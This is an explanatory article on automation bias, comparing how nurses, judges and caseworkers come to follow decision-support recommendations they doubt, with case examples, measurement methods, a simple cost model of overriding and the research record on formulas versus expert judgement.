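# Automation bias and the pressure on practitioners to follow algorithmic recommendations against their own judgement

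## What automation bias is and how it differs from pressure to comply

Automation bias is the tendency of people who work with a computer system to use its output instead of finding and weighing the evidence themselves. Psychologists first applied the term to airline pilots. It now covers many practitioners, meaning people whose job is to exercise trained or official judgement on individual cases, such as doctors, nurses, judges, social workers and benefits caseworkers. Many of them use decision support software, which advises a person but does not act by itself. Its recommendation may be a risk score, an alert, a category or a proposed action, and the practitioner is formally free to reject it. When she follows it against the evidence in front of her, automation bias is one possible explanation. Another is pressure to comply, which means that rejecting the recommendation would have had bad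 consequences for her.

Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center, was caring for a patient with leukaemia when an alert flagged him for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Beebe was sure that the alert was wrong and that the algorithm had not accounted for his leukaemia. But Beebe said hospital rules required nurses to follow the sepsis protocol after an alert unless a physician approved an override, and that a nurse who overrode wrongly could face discipline. Beebe drew blood for the test, although this could expose the patient to infection and add to his costs. The test came back negative. *Nurses vs. AI*, in Becker's Hospital Review, relays the story from the Wall Street Journal and includes UC Davis's reply that the protocol is recommended, not required, and that nurses face no discipline for an override unless it is "blatantly against standards of care."

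In a database, that episode would look like an alert followed by a blood draw. Two other nurses could have left the same entry for different reasons. One, busy with other patients, draws the blood because of the alert, without forming her own view of whether the man is septic. The other examines him and thinks he is fine, but changes her mind when she reads the alert because she concludes that the system has picked up something she missed. Beebe drew the blood while still disagreeing with the alert.

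The nurse who never looked shows automation bias most clearly. The nurse who changed her mind may show it too, if she let the alert override what she had seen at the bedside. But she may have reasoned well if she treated the alert as one more piece of evidence, from a system with a good record. Beebe's case shows pressure to comply. An employer or someone else makes disagreement harder or riskier, with paperwork, monitoring, discipline or blame, for example, and the practitioner follows a recommendation she still thinks is wrong. The distinction matters when choosing a remedy, because a course on the fallibility of algorithms would not have helped Beebe, who already distrusted the alert.

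These costs usually come from the people and rules around the software. Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, was helping in the emergency department when the software flagged an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure for sepsis. The charge nurse, following protocol, told Hart to start intravenous fluids. Hart noticed a dialysis catheter near the woman's collarbone, a sign of failing kidneys, and warned that so much fluid could fill her lungs. The charge nurse insisted because of the alert. Hart refused, and a physician who overheard the argument stepped in. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* reports that the doctor ordered dopamine instead of fluids, while Euronews (2025) reports a slow infusion of fluids. Both accounts describe an override, a decision that departs from the recommendation, which happened only after Hart confronted a senior colleague.

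Pressure can also turn into automation bias over time. Clinicians quoted by Becker's Hospital Review warned that colleagues who are penalized for overriding the algorithm will come to rely on it more. This is a prediction rather than a measured effect, but a nurse who knows she will have to draw blood whatever she thinks has less reason to examine the patient first.

### The definition and its variants

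The standard definition of automation bias comes from Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, psychologists who studied automation with NASA. In 1996 they described it as a tendency to treat "automated cues as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental short cut. Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, note that the definition is still widely used.

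Automation bias concerns how a person decides, whether or not the decision is right. A caseworker who approves every claim the software approves, without opening a file, shows automation bias on the valid claims as well as the bad ones. Nobody notices the bias on the valid claims, so researchers look for it in errors. Mosier and Skitka named two kinds. A commission error is following a wrong recommendation. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a nurse overlooks a septic patient for whom no alert has sounded.

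Beebe's blood draw fits the basic definition of a commission error, because Beebe acted on a wrong alert, but it did not involve automation bias. Counting commission errors can therefore overstate the bias where practitioners face consequences for disagreeing with the system. Omission errors are less likely to be confused with compliance, because when there is no alert, the practitioner has no instruction to follow.

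Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA on five experiments, defines a commission error in more detail, as following an automated directive either without verifying it against other information or in spite of contrary indications from other sources. This definition does not mention pressure. Its two cases roughly match the nurse who never looks and the nurse who looks and then defers, and Skitka designed experiments to find out whether people fail to seek the contrary evidence or see it and discount it.

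The opposite failure is under-reliance, which means rejecting or ignoring correct recommendations. Engineers who study human operators often call it "disuse", and call over-reliance "misuse". Some writers count both as automation bias. Edwards and Veale, in *Slave to the Algorithm?*, a 2017 article on European data protection law, describe automation bias as a phenomenon in which people "either over or under-rely on decision support systems". They use the term to explain how human involvement can exist on paper without affecting the outcome. Only over-reliance can have that effect, because an official who ignores the software is still deciding for herself, perhaps badly. Limiting the term to over-reliance is also more useful in practice, because a remedy for one failure can worsen the other. A warning that makes staff more suspicious of a system may reduce over-reliance but cause some under-reliance.

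Other uses of these terms blur the line between automation bias and pressure to comply. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines the bias as an individual's over-reliance, but also refers to "individuals and organizations" that favour a system's output despite contradictory information. If an organisation can have automation bias, then a hospital rule that obliges nurses to act on every alert is an instance of it, and Beebe counts as a case of the bias despite having disagreed. Conversely, *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment with several AI advisers, uses "conformity pressure" for the pull that participants felt when the advisers agreed with one another, which is a form of persuasion unrelated to discipline or paperwork. "Compliance" is also ambiguous, because in research on alarms it often means responding when the alarm sounds, without implying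 that the person is unwilling.

### From cockpits to benefits offices

Kazim and Tomlinson trace the idea of automation bias to a 1985 article on cockpit crews. Flight computers were then taking over navigation, fault detection and the planning of fuel-efficient routes, partly to reduce human error. Skitka worried that this change would create a new type of error. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues still called automation bias "a recently documented factor" when they tested pilots in simulated flights in "glass cockpits", which show flight information on computer screens.

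Aviation researchers already had a related term, complacency, for operators who stop monitoring an automated task properly while other tasks compete for their attention. Research on complacency and automation bias ran in parallel until Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and proposed a single model based on attention. By then medical researchers were also studying automation bias. In a 2012 review of 74 papers, published in a medical informatics journal, Kate Goddard and colleagues judged the bias "fairly robust" across fields, according to Kazim and Tomlinson.

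Lawyers applied the term to public administration before anyone had run experiments there. *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) examined computer systems that determined eligibility for food stamps and Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. In Colorado, programmers had written more than nine hundred incorrect rules into the software, which produced hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and calculations. Caseworkers in Colorado, California and Texas reviewed and finalised the computers' decisions, but errors still got through. Citron attributed this to automation bias, which turns a suggested answer into "a trusted final decision".

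The Colorado evidence fits that explanation only in part. Citron also records that caseworkers there had to enter fictitious data to get around the system's errors. These caseworkers had noticed that the system was wrong but had no practical way to overrule it. Some of their colleagues may well have trusted the output, but we cannot tell from the errors alone how many trusted it and how many gave up. The first experiments to test officials directly for automation bias came more than a decade later, in the Netherlands, when Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc included civil servants among their participants.

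### Measuring how far people follow

The simplest measure is the override rate, the share of recommendations that practitioners depart from. Laboratory papers tend to report its complement, the agreement fraction, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as the share of all decisions that match the system's. A court or hospital can compute either from records it already keeps, but neither is very informative.

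One reason is that two competent judges agree most of the time anyway. Suppose a doctor and a system each get 90% of yes-or-no cases right, and their mistakes are independent. They will both be right in 81% of cases and both wrong in 1%, so they will agree in 82%, even if the doctor never sees the system's answer.

A second reason is that an override can be good or bad. Suppose a system is wrong in 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and two practitioners each override it 50 times. One overrides only wrong recommendations, while the other overrides at random and so corrects only five errors on average.

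| | Overrides only wrong recommendations | Overrides at random |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the system | 95% | 95% |
| Wrong recommendations caught, out of 100 | 50 | about 5 |
| Right recommendations rejected, out of 900 | 0 | about 45 |
| Correct decisions, out of 1,000 | 950 | about 860 |

Someone who accepted every recommendation without reading it would get 900 cases right. The practitioner who overrides at random gets fewer right, but an auditor who looked only at override rates would judge that practitioner as independent as any other with the same rate.

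*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports the same pattern in real data, from an experiment in which an AI adviser was right on 75% of trials. Between the first and the last of four conditions, following correct advice rose from 50.8% to 58.0% of all trials, and following wrong advice rose from 14.1% to 16.1%. Participants made more correct decisions overall in the last condition, 66.9% against 61.7%, but they were no better at telling good advice from bad. They rejected about 44% of the wrong advice in the first condition and about 36% in the last. Their accuracy rose because they agreed more often with an adviser that was usually right. Following the advice every time would have given them 75% correct decisions, more than they achieved in either condition.

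Experimenters can come closer to measuring influence by asking for an answer before the advice appears and again afterwards. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the participant moves to the system's answer. The equivalent for numerical judgements is the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the advice as a fraction of the initial gap. A caseworker who rates a family's risk at 40, sees a score of 80 and settles on 60 has given the advice a weight of one half. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, points out that neither agreement nor switching shows whether the person was right to follow the advice.

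To measure over-reliance and under-reliance, researchers have to separate cases where the advice was correct from cases where it was wrong. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) does this for cases where the user initially disagreed with the recommendation. It defines over-reliance as the share of wrong recommendations to which the user switches, and under-reliance as the share of correct recommendations to which the user does not switch. A user who never switches therefore scores zero on over-reliance, despite rejecting every correct recommendation in these cases. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that both measures are necessary because appropriate reliance means accepting helpful advice and declining unhelpful advice.

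The most direct test of harm compares accuracy when the advice is wrong with accuracy on the same cases when there is no advice. Without that comparison, errors that practitioners would have made unaided are counted against the system. Skitka's report to NASA describes an early example, in which students monitored simulated flight instruments, half with an automated aid and half without. On six events the aid gave no prompt. Both groups faced these events with the same information, so any extra misses in the aided group came from having the aid. The experiment could not make the same comparison for commission errors, in which people follow a wrong directive, because the unaided group had no directives to follow.

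All these measures record what people do, not what they believe. The careful practitioner in the table let 50 wrong recommendations through. She may not have noticed that they were wrong. Or she may have noticed all 100 errors but needed a supervisor's signature for each override, and asked for it only in the 50 worst cases to keep the supervisor's goodwill. To tell these explanations apart, someone has to ask her privately what she thought, or make overriding easier and see whether she does it more.

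### What different kinds of evidence can answer

Experiments that give people deliberately wrong advice can show whether the advice causes errors, because the experimenter knows the right answer and controls who sees which advice. These experiments test automation bias far better than pressure to comply, because participants rarely risk their jobs by disagreeing. Experiments on pilots and students can isolate the mechanism behind the bias, and experiments on doctors and civil servants can indicate whether professional training protects against it.

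Decision records from systems in use show how often judges or caseworkers depart from recommendations in their actual work and, where the outcome later becomes known, whether departing helped. They show almost nothing about why people followed or rejected a recommendation. Interviews, workplace observation and surveys can reveal those reasons, including private disagreement that was never recorded, but the findings depend on who agrees to talk and what they remember or are willing to admit.

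Beebe and UC Davis disagree about whether a nurse needed permission to override, and experiments cannot settle that kind of dispute. Internal policies, court filings and public inquiries sometimes can, because they may contain the rule itself and the disciplinary record. These documents come mostly from cases that went badly wrong, so they are a poor guide to how common such rules are. Researchers test whether practitioners are right to fear blame by presenting mock jurors or members of the public with a bad outcome and varying whether the practitioner had followed the system. Trials of remedies, such as making a doctor record a diagnosis before the advice appears, can show whether a change in procedure protects independent judgement and how much good advice it leads practitioners to ignore.

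## Why practitioners follow recommendations they doubt

A nurse who doubts an alert may lose the doubt before she acts, or she may still have it when she draws the blood. Psychologists have mostly tried to explain how people lose the doubt, citing mental shortcuts, divided attention, trust and the effort of checking. Economists have focused more on people who still disagree, and on what employers, courts or the public would do to them if they turned out to be wrong. Both kinds of explanation can apply to the same nurse.

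### How a recommendation displaces judgement

Mosier and Skitka's definition of automation bias includes one explanation, that the practitioner uses the output as a short cut and skips the search for evidence. If so, people should examine less evidence when they have a recommendation, and those who examine least should make the most errors when it is wrong. Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi (2019) found both patterns in an experiment on electronic prescribing. Participants with decision support did less checking of whether prescriptions were safe, and when the support was wrong, those who checked less tended to make more prescribing errors. The comparison with unassisted prescribing is good evidence that the software reduced checking. The link between checking and errors is weaker evidence that reduced checking caused the errors, because a careless participant might check less and also make more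 mistakes for other reasons.

A practitioner may also stop checking recommendations because other tasks need her attention, which is how Parasuraman and Manzey explained complacency in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. If so, a nurse with one patient should catch errors that she would miss with eight. But in a research review, *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) also found automation bias in people who had only one task, typically diagnosis rather than monitoring, and a recommendation that was hard to check. They suggested that the bias depends on cognitive load, the amount of mental work a decision demands, whether or not that work comes from doing several tasks at once. They also warned that few of the studies reported a statistical test against a control group.

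On this view, the time and effort needed to check a recommendation matter a great deal. A pharmacist can check a dose against a reference table in seconds. A caseworker who doubts a family's risk score may have to phone a school and read years of files, so we should expect her to defer more often, even on a quiet day. The evidence is mixed. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), Lyell and colleagues varied the complexity of the task and interrupted some participants, and neither change affected the number of automation bias errors. This counts against a simple rule that more load produces more bias. It may be weaker evidence against the idea that checking effort matters, since a complicated prescription can still be quick to check.

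Alberdi and colleagues (2009) object to the word "complacency" because, they argue, it often seems the natural explanation when the real cause is a more complex process of deciding under uncertainty. How a person uses the computer's help depends on the case, the person's skill and the design of the software, and these affect one another. A radiologist who knows she tends to miss faint marks might sensibly rely on computer prompts to find them. She might then miss a mark that the software also misses, and telling her to be more vigilant would not help much.

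Trust may also explain why practitioners follow recommendations they doubt. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, found that people tend to rely on automation they trust and reject automation they do not, but that trust "guides – but does not completely determine – reliance". Hoff and Bashir's (2015) review, also called *Trust in automation*, sorted the influences on trust from 127 studies into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general readiness to trust machines. Situational trust varies with the setting, including the person's workload and confidence in their own skill that day. Learned trust comes from what the person knows about the system and how it has performed.

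Learned trust can change quickly. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, ran three studies with students, who at first considered an automated aid trustworthy. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers explained why the aid might err. The explanation increased trust and reliance even when this was unwarranted. We should therefore expect new users to follow recommendations too readily and users who have seen failures to follow them too little. Trust explains well why a new caseworker defers to a system, but not why a veteran who has watched it fail for years still follows it.

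Anchoring, the tendency for a number seen early to pull later estimates towards it, could affect even a practitioner who doubts a recommendation. A caseworker who thinks a score of 80 is far too high may adjust downwards from 80 and stop too soon. If anchoring is at work, people should follow a recommendation more when they see it before forming a view. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) cites two studies, one by Green and Chen and one by Fogliato and colleagues, in which people adhered more closely to recommendations shown at the start than to those shown after they had given a provisional judgement. However, people may also dislike changing an answer they have already given, which could produce the same result without anchoring.

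Finally, a practitioner may feel less responsible for a decision she shares with a computer, as she might if she shared it with a colleague. She may then check less, or feel less guilty about going against her own judgement. If this is the cause, making her personally answerable for accuracy should make her more careful. But if her manager will ask only why she departed from the recommendation, being answerable gives her a reason to follow it.

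### How an organisation makes disagreement costly

Accepting a recommendation may take one click, while rejecting it takes a written reason or a call to a senior colleague. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026) cites a finding by Heudel and colleagues that automation bias is especially strong under time pressure, in ambiguous or rare cases, and where the interface encourages clinicians to accept recommendations by default without giving a reason. An employer that requires reasons only for overrides adds work only for practitioners who disagree. It could instead require a reason for every decision, or for none.

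A caseworker with eight cases can spare ten minutes to fill in a form explaining an override, but one with forty has to take that time from another family. She also has less time to check the recommendation. So if staff override less as caseloads rise, we cannot tell from that alone whether they have stopped noticing errors or stopped contesting them.

Managers can add to the pressure by monitoring override rates. A practitioner who overrides more often than her colleagues may expect questions even if all her overrides were right, while nobody counts the wrong recommendations her colleagues let through. The pressure may be greater if her manager has told staff to follow the system, because an override is then disobedience and she can get into trouble for it even when the patient benefits.

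Overriding a recommendation can also expose practitioners to blame if the decision turns out badly. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that American doctors facing a malpractice claim must show that they did not deviate from accepted medical practice. A doctor who rejected an algorithm's advice before a patient came to harm is therefore likely to attract more scrutiny than one who followed it. Doctors also risk more by skipping a test and missing a disease, which may lead to a lawsuit, than by ordering an unnecessary test, which may annoy an insurer. Similarly, a judge who jails someone harmless is unlikely to hear about it, because nobody can observe what the defendant would have done if released. If practitioners follow recommendations to avoid blame, they would be expected to follow cautious ones, such as "detain" or "test", more often than lenient ones. Inattention alone would not obviously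 explain such a difference.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, turns the point about blame into a theory of how judges set bail. In Kentucky, a judge decides whether a defendant must post money to leave jail. Some defendants cannot pay and stay in jail, which has some cost for the judge. If the judge does not require money, the defendant goes free, and an arrest or a missed court date will then look like the judge's mistake. In Albright's model the judge compares the two expected costs and requires money when

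probability of misconduct × cost of a visible mistake > probability of detention × cost of detention.

In an invented example, half of the defendants who must post money stay in jail, and a judge gives each detention a weight of 1 and each visible mistake a weight of 10. She will require money from anyone whose chance of misconduct exceeds 5%. The state legislature then recommends release without money for such defendants, so when one of them commits a crime, the judge can point to the recommendation. If this halves the weight she gives a visible mistake, her cut-off rises to 10%. She now releases defendants with a 7% risk without requiring money, even though her estimate of their risk hasn't changed.

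A change in Kentucky law made it possible to test whether recommendations protect judges from blame or, as is usually assumed, only inform them. Before June 2011, judges could already learn whether the state's algorithm rated a defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. The new law recommended release without money bail for low and moderate risk but did not change how risk was calculated. If recommendations only inform, judges who already knew the risk level should not have changed their decisions, because they learned nothing new about the defendant. Lenient decisions should have risen for low and moderate risk only if recommendations also protect judges from blame. Albright's estimate that lenient decisions rose by 30–40% in borderline cases favours this second explanation. However, judges might also have followed the new recommendation out of deference to the legislature rather than to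 avoid blame.

An algorithm's recommendation can shield practitioners from blame when they follow it, but a recommendation to be cautious also makes leniency riskier for them. Albright quotes a school therapist describing the position of someone who ignores a high-risk flag: "and you're just going to let them go?"

### Blame for systems people barely control

Albright's judge avoids blame by following the recommendation, but *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes people who cannot avoid it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's analogy, a human operator absorbs the blame when a complex automated system fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

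In 1979, a valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators concluded from their instruments that there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps, and part of the reactor core melted. Early news reports blamed human error, although the control room had no direct reading of the water level and managers had ignored recurring trouble with clogged filters. Elish sees the same pattern in the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. American news outlets focused on the pilots' confusion after ice blocked the airspeed sensors. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but it had not yet replaced the ones on that aircraft.

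The operators at Three Mile Island had overridden an automatic safety system, and the autopilot on Flight 447 had disconnected and left the pilots in control, so neither crew got into trouble by following a wrong recommendation. These accidents show that people can take the blame for acting against automation or without it. Elish's later example is closer to the case of a practitioner who follows bad advice. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its software misidentified her. Uber's self-driving mode had also disabled the car's factory automatic braking. The local police chief nevertheless suspected that Uber was not at fault and would not rule out charges against the safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency.

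Elish does not claim that this happens with every system. When software in the Therac-25 radiation machine caused massive overdoses in the 1980s, people sued the manufacturer, and newspapers reported a computer error. Elish also writes about public perceptions of blame, which may differ from legal liability.

Fear of blame gives a practitioner a reason to follow a recommendation she doubts only if she would be blamed more for a mistaken override than for following a mistaken recommendation. If she would take the same blame for a bad outcome either way, it gives her no reason to prefer following.

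### A model of when she overrides

A simple illustrative model, with made-up numbers, makes it easier to compare the personal consequences of following and overriding a recommendation. Let q be the probability the practitioner assigns to the recommendation being wrong. Let F be the harm to her from following a wrong recommendation, V the harm to her from overriding a right one, and k the effort that overriding requires whether or not she is right.

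If she follows, her expected cost is qF. If she overrides, it is k + (1 − q)V. She overrides only if following would cost her more, which happens when

q > (V + k)/(F + V).

| Situation | F | V | k | How sure she must be that the system is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal blame, effortless override | 1 | 1 | 0 | more than 50% |
| Equal blame, some paperwork | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | more than 60% |
| A mistaken override costs three times as much | 1 | 3 | 0.2 | more than 80% |
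| Following brings cover, which halves its cost | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | more than 80% |
| The paperwork costs more than following a wrong recommendation | 1 | 3 | 1.2 | she never overrides |

A practitioner who overrides the system only when she is at least 80% sure it is wrong will still follow it when she is 70% sure. Her employer can create this threshold by punishing mistaken overrides or by excusing people who follow mistaken recommendations. Both policies have the same effect on her decision in this example, although excusing people looks much kinder.

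When she is certain (q = 1), there is no chance of a mistaken override, so even a very large V will not stop her from overriding. Only k can, once it is at least as large as F. McLaughlin and Spiess reach the same result in a more general model. Their main version penalises only departures that turn out to be mistakes, but when they add a fixed penalty for any departure, a decision-maker may follow a recommendation that she knows is wrong. Fear of a lawsuit therefore mainly affects people who have some doubt about their own view, while paperwork or a manager's order can also stop people who have none.

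McLaughlin and Spiess also derive V, the extra penalty for a mistaken override, from loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one values an equal gain. They assume that people judge the result against what the recommended action would have produced. Suppose wrongly overriding the system and wrongly following it are equally bad, and a doctor weighs losses twice as heavily as gains. A mistaken override then feels like a loss of 2 and a correct one like a gain of 1, so she needs to be more than 67% sure that the system is wrong before overriding it. Even a self-employed doctor could therefore follow a recommendation against her own judgement.

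Incentives can also push people to override too much. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) models a manager evaluating a worker's forecasts or decisions, such as a treasury employee's cash flow projections. Following the algorithm can damage the worker's reputation, because the manager may conclude that the worker has nothing to add. In the formula above, a reputational reward for overriding acts as a negative k. With F and V both at 1 and a reward of 0.4, the threshold falls to 30%, so the worker may override an algorithm they think is probably right.

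### How costs and beliefs affect each other

So far q has been fixed, but a practitioner's potential losses also affect whether she finds out that a recommendation is wrong. Suppose a system is wrong one time in ten and a careful check always reveals the error. If she never checks, she follows every recommendation, and her expected loss is 0.1 × F per case. If she checks, she loses k instead of F when the system is wrong, which reduces her expected loss by 0.1 × (F − k) per case, not counting the time the check takes. With F at 1, the reduction is 0.08 if k is 0.2, but only 0.04 if k is 0.6. Once k reaches 1, she has no selfish reason to check.

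Most checks are less conclusive. If the best evidence she could find would make her only 70% sure that the system was wrong, and she won't override it unless she is 80% sure, she will follow the recommendation whatever she finds. The fear of blame then also makes checking pointless. An observer would see her accept recommendations without looking at the evidence. This is automation bias by any definition, although pressure produced it. The clinicians in Becker's Hospital Review predicted that colleagues who face penalties for overriding would behave this way.

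The calculation also implies that she has less reason to check more accurate software. If the system is wrong one time in a hundred, the same check saves her only 0.008.

Following an aid's recommendations can also hide the errors that would otherwise lower a practitioner's trust in it. The students in Dzindolet's study lost confidence in the aid when they saw its errors. A judge who follows every recommendation to detain will rarely see such an error, because a defendant in jail cannot show that release would have been safe, so the judge's trust may stay high for years.

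### Observations that would separate the explanations

One way to study the effect of blame is to compare decisions made when the risk of blame differs but the information is the same. Elections come close to providing this comparison. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) reports that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and that release decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. Judges' trust in an algorithm is unlikely to change with the electoral calendar, so public scrutiny is the better explanation. But judges may become harsher before elections with or without an algorithm. To show that they were also using the recommendation to protect themselves from blame, a researcher would have to find that they also followed recommendations to release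 more often before elections.

An employer could also stop requiring a written reason for overrides. Practitioners who had been silently disagreeing would probably start overriding at once. Some of the increase might come from people who had not checked the recommendations before, because easier overrides make checking more worthwhile. Records of what staff open on screen would help distinguish the two groups. If staff override more but spend no more time on the evidence than before, they probably had doubts all along.

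The reverse test makes checking easier without changing the consequences of overriding, for example by putting the contrary evidence next to the recommendation. If errors fall, people had probably been missing the evidence. If they don't, the researcher has to ask practitioners what they privately believe, preferably both before and after they see the recommendation. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a study by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians became more confident after using a conversational AI, even when they had switched from a right answer to a wrong one. A doctor who has switched this way may not remember how strongly she first disagreed.

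### What the model leaves out

The model allows only two choices, but practitioners often find others. The physician in Hart's case neither gave the fluids as the protocol required nor simply ignored the alert. The Colorado caseworkers whom Citron describes entered fictitious data to get around the software, and a database could easily record this as agreement. F and V also depend on what the practitioner expects to happen to her, and she may be wrong about that. Beebe and UC Davis, for example, disagreed about when an override could lead to discipline.

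The model's larger omission is the practitioner's concern for her patient. Suppose she cares about him as well as herself, and either mistake would hurt him equally. Adding 10 to both F and V in the third row of the table lowers her threshold from 80% to 55%, because his welfare now outweighs the difference in blame. But one mistake is often worse for the patient than the other. Failing to treat sepsis can kill him, while an unnecessary blood test usually does little harm. If missing the infection is twenty times as bad as doing an unnecessary test, a nurse who thought only of her patient would follow the alert unless she was more than 95% sure it was wrong.

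## When it is rational to follow a recommendation one disagrees with

Even a nurse who thinks only of her patient has to judge how likely the alert is to be wrong, and her disagreement may be weaker evidence of that than it feels. Researchers have compared expert judgement with simple formulas for nearly a century, and the formulas have usually done at least as well. So a practitioner who follows a recommendation against her own view may be making the best choice available to her, rather than showing automation bias or giving in to pressure.

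### The record of formulas against experts

In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 parolees in Illinois. He scored each prisoner by counting how many of 21 equally weighted factors, such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offences, pointed towards success on parole. Three prison psychiatrists who made their own predictions did slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed, but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, describe this as the earliest such comparison they know of.

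In a 1954 book, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared "clinical" prediction, in which a person weighs the evidence in her head, with "statistical" prediction, in which a fixed procedure combines it. In every study the statistical method did as well as the experts or better. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl restated the case in *Science* in 1989. Grove and four colleagues then pooled 136 studies of predictions about health and human behaviour, and published the full analysis in 2000. In Grove and Meehl's summary of it, 64 studies favoured the statistical method, 8 favoured the experts and 64 were roughly a tie. A study counted as favouring one side only if the difference was at least about as large as 60% correct against 50%. The eight studies that favoured the experts had nothing obvious in common, and experienced experts did little better than inexperienced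 ones.

In most of these studies, the experts had all the data the formula used and more. In 1943, for example, Theodore Sarbin compared college counsellors with an equation that predicted first-year grades from an aptitude test and the student's high school record. The counsellors also had personality and interest tests, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. Their predictions were as accurate as the equation's for women and less accurate for men. Extra information evidently helps only if people use it well. Grove and Meehl think most disagreements with a formula may arise because people weight the same facts poorly and inconsistently across cases.

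The philosophers Bishop and Trout conclude that experts making high-stakes judgements would sometimes do better to use "a simple formula that a smart 8-year-old could solve" and accept its answers.

That conclusion goes further than the studies do, at least for decision support. They mostly compare an expert working alone with a formula working alone, rather than testing a practitioner who normally follows the formula but departs from it for a special reason. Researchers also knew how accurate each formula was, whereas a caseworker often does not know how accurate her software is. Grove and Meehl reply that an agency can find out cheaply by having a clerk tally hits and misses over a few hundred cases. They add that clinicians who have not tallied their own predictions in this way are not entitled to assume that they would beat the formula.

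### The broken leg

Meehl also gave the best-known argument for overriding a formula. Suppose an equation gives Professor X an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday. A researcher then learns that X has broken a thigh bone and is in a hip cast. It would be absurd to stick to 84%. The equation's builders left out broken legs because they are rare, but there are many kinds of rare fact, and together they could affect many cases.

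Practitioners often defend their overrides this way. Grove and Meehl answer with arithmetic. When the clinician and the formula agree on a yes-or-no prediction, they are both right or both wrong. If the clinician were usually right when they disagreed, she would be more accurate than the formula overall. The studies show she isn't, so most of her departures from the formula must be mistakes.

A clinician's good overrides could be hidden among her bad ones. In a hypothetical example, a clinician and a formula agree on 800 of 1,000 cases and are right in 720 of them. Of the 200 disagreements, 30 involve "broken legs", decisive facts that the formula leaves out, and the clinician is right in 27. The other 170 arise because she weighs ordinary facts inconsistently, and she is right in only 60 of those.

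| Who decides | Correct predictions out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| The clinician, in every case | 807 |
| The formula, in every case | 833 |
| The formula, except where there is a real broken leg | 857 |
| The clinician, but she must ignore broken legs | 783 |

Following the formula in every case is more accurate than following the clinician in every case, but the best policy keeps the 30 good overrides. The last row illustrates a risk that Grove and Meehl raise. If training persuades clinicians to distrust their judgement about broken-leg exceptions but doesn't reduce their everyday inconsistency, accuracy falls.

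The best policy works only if the clinician can recognise a broken leg. Suppose she believes she has found a broken leg in 100 of the 200 disagreements, but only 30 of them are real. The total drops to about 836, barely better than the formula alone. Grove and Meehl therefore suggest that clinicians should set a high threshold for overriding, if research shows that such overrides help at all. In 1996 they knew of no study that had tested this. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) cites later work by Balakrishnan and colleagues, who found that people relied on algorithms too much when their own insight was more valuable and too little when it was less valuable.

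The hip cast is an easy case because anyone can see it and everyone knows it will keep X at home. The dialysis catheter that Adam Hart noticed is almost as easy, since it was visible and clinicians know why it matters. A caseworker's feeling that a father is hiding something is a much harder case, because she may be wrong both about whether he is hiding something and about what that would predict.

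A fact that justifies overriding a recommendation must also be missing from the formula. A judge who raises a risk score because of a long criminal record has probably counted the record twice. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) argues that the practical question is often whether human judgement can improve on the best algorithm an organisation can deploy, rather than whether people beat an algorithm on average. Someone who is less accurate than the algorithm overall can still improve its predictions if she has information that is not in the database.

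### How much a disagreement should count

Suppose a system answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time and a practitioner 80% of the time. Yes and no are equally likely beforehand, each party is equally accurate on both kinds of case, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The system is right and the practitioner wrong in 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 of all cases. The practitioner is right and the system wrong in 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Given a disagreement, the probability that the system is right is therefore

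0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08) ≈ 69%.

If only accuracy matters, she should follow the system, although it will be wrong in nearly a third of their disagreements. But if she has seen something like a broken leg, and such information is right 98% of the time, the two products become 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018 and 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.098, and the probability that the system is right falls to about 16%. Under these assumptions, she should follow whichever of the two is more reliable on the particular case.

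Neither figure is easy to know. She may feel 98% sure but be right in only 85% of such cases, and the system would then still be more likely to be right when they disagree (61% of the time). The system's 90% accuracy is also an average. A sepsis model might be right for 90% of all patients but only 60% of those with leukaemia. If a nurse is right 80% of the time, the model would be right in only 27% of their disagreements about leukaemia patients.

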